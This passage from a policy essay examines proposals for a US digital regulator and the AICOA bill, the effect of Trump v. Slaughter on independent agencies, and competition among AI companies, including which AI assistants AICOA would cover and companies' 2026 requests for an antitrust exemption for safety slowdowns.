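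Half of Moss's argument supports Slaiman. Moss predicts that Congress would have to keep amending AICOA's list of banned conduct as technology changed, and Lewis had made the same point in 2023 as a reason to create an agency. If Moss is also right about courts, Slaiman's wish for both the bill and a regulator makes more sense than the bill alone. But Moss did not want both, and she held that the Sherman Act already works well in this sector. That view is hard to reconcile with her doubts about judges, since the advertising technology case required Judge Brinkema to study auctions and software in great detail.

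Her argument is a stronger objection to the order in which the proposals have advanced. AICOA reached committee votes and the proposal for a regulator did not, so the most likely outcome was always the one she criticises, a law without a regulator. How bad that would be depends on the rule. A judge can decide whether Google's placement of its own map harms competition, because courts weigh similar evidence in ordinary antitrust cases. But Moss and Slaiman are both probably right that a regulator would be better at keeping two social networks connected through years of software updates.

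### Capture, speech and cost

The oldest objection to specialised agencies is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. In *Antitrust Hearing*, a response to the February 2021 hearing, Vehafric predicted that large corporations would make a digital regulator "their playground" and compared it to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroad regulator that Congress abolished in the 1990s. Public Knowledge can hardly dismiss this danger, because its own case against using the FCC rests on a milder version of it. Feld's telephone example is also awkward, because the FCC, the industry's expert regulator, approved T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint, one of the mergers he listed as having rebuilt a concentrated industry.

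The bill would bar commissioners, their staff and their immediate families from owning shares in companies that the commission significantly regulates, though only staff could receive waivers. This addresses the crudest form of influence but not the platforms' information advantage. Hal Singer, who favoured a tribunal to police discrimination, warned the House that platforms could game such a tribunal because they know more than it does. Public Knowledge's main safeguard is to let the FTC and the states act when the new agency will not. This is sensible, but companies would then answer to several enforcers at once.

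Blaze Media's *Democratic Sens. Bennet and Welch seek to create new federal agency* described the bill as a plan to regulate speech and behaviour online. That description is partisan and overstated, since the bill's listed rules on content moderation concern disclosure and risk assessment. Public Knowledge's plan for government guidelines on moderation is more open to this objection. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's choice and ordering of posts can be protected expression, so courts might strike down binding guidelines, and even voluntary ones could pressure platforms. Slaiman's competition argument does not need the guidelines, so her side would lose little by dropping them and would remove what most alarms conservatives.

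The commission in the 2022 bill would have cost $100 million in its first year and $500 million a year by its fifth, according to Tech Policy Press. The fifth-year cost is more than the FTC's 2024 budget of roughly $425 million, which makes the claim of cost-effectiveness doubtful. But $500 million is still small compared with the companies' revenues.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

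Bennet and Welch designed their commission as a traditional independent agency. Its five members would serve five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court removed the main legal support for such agencies. The case concerned Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the FTC commissioner for whom Slaiman had worked. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that President Trump dismissed her in March 2025 because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities.

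The Court held by six votes to three that Congress cannot protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection. The majority reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against private parties or sues in the government's name, and that the president must be able to remove whoever exercises that power. This reasoning would apply to a digital regulator that wrote binding rules. The Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors on the same day, but it relied on the Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new agency would not have.

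Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes a member of the minority party, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But a president who can dismiss the minority members can leave no one to cast that vote, and the agency may then be unable to act. Such rules would also slow an agency promoted mainly for its speed.

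The ruling makes the objection about speech much stronger, because any president could now direct the people who write the guidelines. It also weakens the case against AICOA's reliance on courts. A president cannot dismiss federal judges, and state attorneys general can bring cases under AICOA even if federal enforcers will not. Slaiman testified in 2021, when *Humphrey's Executor* was still law.

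### Political support

The proposal has never come close to passing. Bennet's bill had one co-sponsor in the Senate when he reintroduced it, and the bibliography by Lenhart and Ramzanali lists no version of it in the current Congress. The idea had some Republican support. In 2023, Lindsey Graham joined Elizabeth Warren on a bill for a similar commission, which also did not pass.

George Washington University and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator brought together many people who had written earlier proposals, including Feld and Kimmelman, on 25 February 2026, according to the organisers' account, *Designing a New Digital Regulator* (Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics, 2026). Slaiman is not among the named participants, though some asked not to be named. The resulting list of open questions, *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali,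 2026), includes how to prevent capture, whether an industry fee should fund the agency, whether a commission or a single director should run it, and how recent Supreme Court decisions should affect its design. One of those decisions ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so a regulator with a vague mandate could lose many of its rules in court.

Interoperability has had broader appeal than the agency. At the February 2021 hearing, Ken Buck, the subcommittee's senior Republican, endorsed both interoperability and data portability and compared them to the 1996 law that lets people keep their phone number when they change carriers. A specific interoperability law enforced by an existing agency would be easier to pass and to defend in court than a new commission. It would also be close to what Slaiman asked the House for at the hearing.

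## How the argument is applied to artificial intelligence

Slaiman's 2021 testimony dealt with markets that a few companies already dominated. Public Knowledge hoped the government would act sooner on artificial intelligence. In December 2023, Public Knowledge signed a letter from The Tech Oversight Project (2023) and other advocacy groups. The letter praised many parts of President Biden's executive order on AI but asked for further action against anticompetitive behaviour in the industry. Public Knowledge published a fuller argument in 2024, while Judge Mehta was still deciding whether Google had an illegal monopoly in search. That article closely follows Slaiman's account of gatekeeper power, but it was the organisation's publication and the wording may not be hers.

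### Why AI might end up with the same companies

Public Knowledge's argument starts from the idea that even a monopolist can lose its position when technology changes, and that monopolists often turn to anticompetitive conduct at such moments. When people moved from computers to phones, Facebook struggled and Instagram thrived, so Facebook bought Instagram. In the 1990s, Microsoft controlled the operating system that software makers needed to reach computer users, and it realised that the web browser could take over that role. Microsoft used several tactics to shut out the browser company Netscape, and the government sued.

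The Microsoft example is stronger because an appeals court agreed in 2001 that Microsoft had broken the law. Meta won its case over Instagram, although the judge did not rule on how the purchase affected competition in 2012. Both examples also leave out incumbents' failures, such as Microsoft's attempt to put Windows on phones, which it abandoned after spending years and a great deal of money on it.

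Public Knowledge thought the incumbents had seen AI coming and had prepared for it for years. Its main evidence was OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had hoped to keep it a non-profit, but he needed immense computing power and so agreed to a partnership with Microsoft. According to AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, OpenAI got cloud computing at a fraction of the cost, and Microsoft got billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a share of OpenAI's future revenue. Microsoft would therefore profit from OpenAI's success even if its own AI products did badly.

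The companies were also competing for training data, which they licensed, scraped from the web or already held. Skilled researchers were scarce. Training is a large fixed cost, which a company pays once however many customers it has. A model that costs $1 billion to train costs $100 per user if it has 10 million users, but only $1 per user if it has a billion. Public Knowledge concluded that AI might come to be dominated by one company or a small group even more readily than the markets that platforms dominate today.

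That comparison is doubtful. Slaiman's account of Facebook relied heavily on network effects, which are much weaker for a chatbot because it is useful to people whose friends have never tried it. High fixed costs can still leave room for several companies in a market this large. But an assistant that has learned someone's habits over several years could be hard to leave, which would be closer to the lock-in she described.

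### What Public Knowledge proposed

Public Knowledge listed AICOA first among its remedies, to stop gatekeepers from keeping their power through self-preferencing. It also asked for continued antitrust enforcement, a privacy law, public investment in AI and, ultimately, a digital regulator. The privacy law would keep some personal data away from AI companies, but it might also help the incumbents, which have already collected a lot of it.

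Of the article's proposals, utility-style regulation of cloud computing most directly addressed the problem the article had identified. The article does not go into detail, but a utility generally has to serve every customer on fair terms, often at regulator-approved prices. Under such a rule, Microsoft could not give its own AI teams priority access to scarce chips while a start-up waited. The rule would be hard to administer because a chip reserved for six months is worth more than one Microsoft can take back tomorrow, so someone would have to decide what counts as equal treatment. Slaiman wanted an agency to provide this kind of continuing technical supervision.

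Public investment would also fund a "full-stack" public option, meaning computing, models and services that could compete with private ones. A government could hardly match the largest cloud companies' spending, but it could still make it cheaper to enter the market by giving researchers computing time and running open models.

Public Knowledge thought that the industry would probably consolidate around existing gatekeepers despite these measures, and it treated this as a reason to regulate AI more firmly. If customers cannot leave a company whose products discriminate against them or invade their privacy, the law has to deal with those harms directly. The group still wanted competition, because even a rival that never wins can make a dominant company pay attention to its customers. It most feared that four companies would control much of the economy, free of the "dual accountability mechanisms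 of government and competition". This part of the argument holds up well, because a rule against biased algorithms and a rule against self-preferencing address different problems, and Congress could sensibly pass either one without the other.

The article also warned that AI could upend labour markets, a topic closer to Slaiman's current work on AI and working people. Her FAS profile does not mention a bill or policy. AICOA would do little to help workers directly, because it protects businesses that depend on platforms.

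### The prediction in late 2026

*Antitrust & AI supply chains*, a law article, discusses whether AI models will disrupt the existing gatekeepers or entrench them. By the end of 2026 they had done some of both. The strongest public models come from Google, an incumbent, and two newer companies, OpenAI (founded in 2015) and Anthropic (founded in 2021). Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had the money, data and computing power, but none of them has a model in the leading group, so those inputs were not enough to determine who would build the best models.

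The International Center for Law & Economics, which is generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, anticipated this objection in 2024. It recalled that critics once called Google's "data monopoly" unassailable and made similar claims about Facebook, Amazon and Uber, and it treated the alarm over AI as a repeat of those claims. The record since then supports its view on AI models.

Public Knowledge did better on computing power. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* noted in 2025 that the main companies had hardly changed in two years, and that Microsoft backed OpenAI while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. A former FTC litigation official argued in the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem* that the cloud giants are taking controlling stakes so that the industry develops in ways that suit their infrastructure. "Controlling" is too strong for Anthropic, in which Amazon and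 Google hold minority stakes. But the cloud giants have far more resources than the AI developers they back. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reported that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November.

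OpenAI has loosened its ties to Microsoft by buying computing power elsewhere, including from Amazon under a $38 billion contract announced in November 2025. It now depends on several large companies instead of one, which gives it more bargaining power.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give newcomers another way to enter the market. The best are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. Public Knowledge did not foresee in its article that Chinese companies would supply them. Open-weight models limit what a closed provider can charge for anything short of the latest capabilities. A start-up that builds on one still needs computers to serve its customers, and will often rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

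### Generative AI in the Google search case

Public Knowledge also relied on testimony from the Google trial by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said that generative AI did not change the fundamentals of the search market. It inferred that Google's default contracts would keep holding back Microsoft and Apple, Google's two largest potential competitors. Nadella was well placed to know, but he also ran a rival search engine and had a reason to describe Google as impossible to displace.

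Judge Mehta saw more change in his remedies opinion of September 2025. He wrote that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft, and this was one of his reasons for restraint. But he still considered Google dominant in search and worried that it could carry that dominance into AI, so he applied the ban on exclusive distribution deals to its Gemini assistant as well as its search engine.

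The opinion weakens the claim that AI had not changed the search market, but it supports Public Knowledge's concern about default placement. Mehta would have had little reason to restrict deals for Gemini if he had thought placement did not matter for AI. The opinion also shows that existing antitrust law can apply to an AI product before it dominates any market. But Mehta could restrict these deals only because Google had already lost a case about search, and no such ruling binds the other companies.

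### Which AI companies AICOA would reach

The 2026 U.S. Senate bill includes digital assistants in its definition of an online platform, and a chatbot that answers questions from a large body of information would fit that definition. The 2021 version also included digital assistants, which at the time meant products such as Siri and Alexa. Whether the bill applies to a platform also depends on the owner's revenue and the number of American users.

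| Product | Owner's annual revenue | Likely position under AICOA |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | Above $175 billion | Covered if its users count together with those of Google Search |
| Microsoft's Copilot | Above $175 billion | Depends on how many Americans use it |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | About $50 billion | Exempt, unless Microsoft legally controls OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Claude | Below $175 billion | Exempt, unless Amazon or Google legally controls Anthropic |
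| Large cloud services | Above $175 billion | Probably exempt, because their direct customers are mostly businesses |

The entry for Gemini reflects a rule on similar platforms. If one company runs two platforms with substantially similar functions, the bill counts their users together and covers both if the total is high enough. A new Google assistant could therefore be covered almost as soon as it launched.

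OpenAI's revenue would have to average three and a half times its present level over two years for the bill to cover the company on its own. But the bill treats anyone who holds at least 25% of a company's stock as controlling it. Microsoft's stake was about 27% when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and new investors may have diluted it since. If Microsoft still holds at least 25%, ChatGPT would count under the bill as part of Microsoft, which has more than enough revenue, and would be covered if enough Americans use it. OpenAI's duties to other businesses could therefore depend on whether Microsoft holds 26% or 24% of its shares, a difference that has little to do with gatekeeper power.

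If ChatGPT is exempt, the bill would not protect a business that reaches its customers mainly through ChatGPT, even if those customers use no other assistant. Supporters might accept this for now, because it leaves a challenger to Google free to grow. The exemption of cloud services is a more serious gap, because computing power is the bottleneck that Public Knowledge described most fully for AI, and the remedy at the top of its list would barely address it.

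AICOA would be most useful to AI companies on phones. Suppose Google lets Gemini read what is on an Android screen and act inside other apps, but refuses ChatGPT the same access. OpenAI uses Android to reach customers, so it is a business user, and an enforcer could challenge the refusal. Google would have to prove that the refusal does not materially harm competition or that security requires it. The security argument is stronger here than for maps in search results, because an attacker who took control of an assistant that can read messages and make payments could do serious damage. Google would still have to show that a milder measure, such as certifying rival assistants, would not be enough. A judge could also order Google to open the feature for up to 120 days while the case continued. Because the market changes so quickly, that temporary access could matter more than the final judgment.

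Chinese companies would get none of this, since the bill excludes them from its definition of a business user. An American start-up that runs a Chinese open-weight model would normally still qualify.

### The sponsors' statement on AI development

AICOA's sponsors say that the bill would not authorise enforcers to dictate AI development. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice* lists this as a safeguard, along with similar assurances about product design, ranking policy and content. The committee's fact sheet adds that the bill targets only exclusionary conduct. But the bill contains no clause on AI development, so the assurance is the sponsors' interpretation of the text.

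This interpretation is mostly fair. The bill does not limit how capable a model may be or require platforms to disclose or license trade secrets, so a court probably could not make Google reveal the inner workings of Gemini. One clear exception is that the ban on misusing business users' data could apply if Amazon trained a shopping assistant on its sellers' non-public data and used it to promote competing products. The assurance about ranking policy is harder to accept, given the bill's ranking ban.

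### Will the rules date quickly?

AI seems likely to require the repeated amendments Moss predicted sooner than search or shopping would. The wording of the ranking ban should last fairly well, since it applies to "any user interface" and would cover a spoken answer as well as a page of links. The bigger problem is proving a violation, because an investigator can inspect the list on a search page, but a chatbot may recommend a single hotel and phrase the answer differently each time. An enforcer would have to ask the same questions thousands of times, count how often the assistant favoured its owner's services, and compare the result with a neutral standard that nobody has yet written.

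A regulator could write such a standard and revise it, but the sponsors now promote AICOA partly by saying that it relies on judges "rather than burdensome agency regulations". Some companies the bill should help are satisfied with that approach. Replit, which makes AI coding tools, and Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, endorsed the 2026 bill.

### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

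In 2026 several AI companies asked for looser antitrust law for the sake of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September calling on the industry to slow down, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI made a similar pledge and paused training of its strongest models. On 29 September leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

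A company can slow down by itself without breaking antitrust law, but an agreement among competitors to do so is riskier because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. AI companies therefore approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported. The administration's phrase implies that the companies want protection from competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Another senior American official was more cautious, saying in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether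 they were a problem.

A company that stops alone may lose its customers to one that continues. But an agreement to slow down would also protect today's leading companies from each other's competition, and a broad exemption could cover much more than safety. Congress could limit this risk by exempting only specific safety measures, for a fixed period and with a public authority's approval. That would fit Public Knowledge's 2024 principle better than a general exemption, because government would supervise the companies where competition no longer constrained them.

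ProMarket's *Big Tech*, a page of articles on competition policy, includes an argument that states could facilitate a slowdown in AI development without the federal government. Federal antitrust law generally does not apply to private conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. To provide that supervision, most states would first have to hire officials who understand how companies train AI models.
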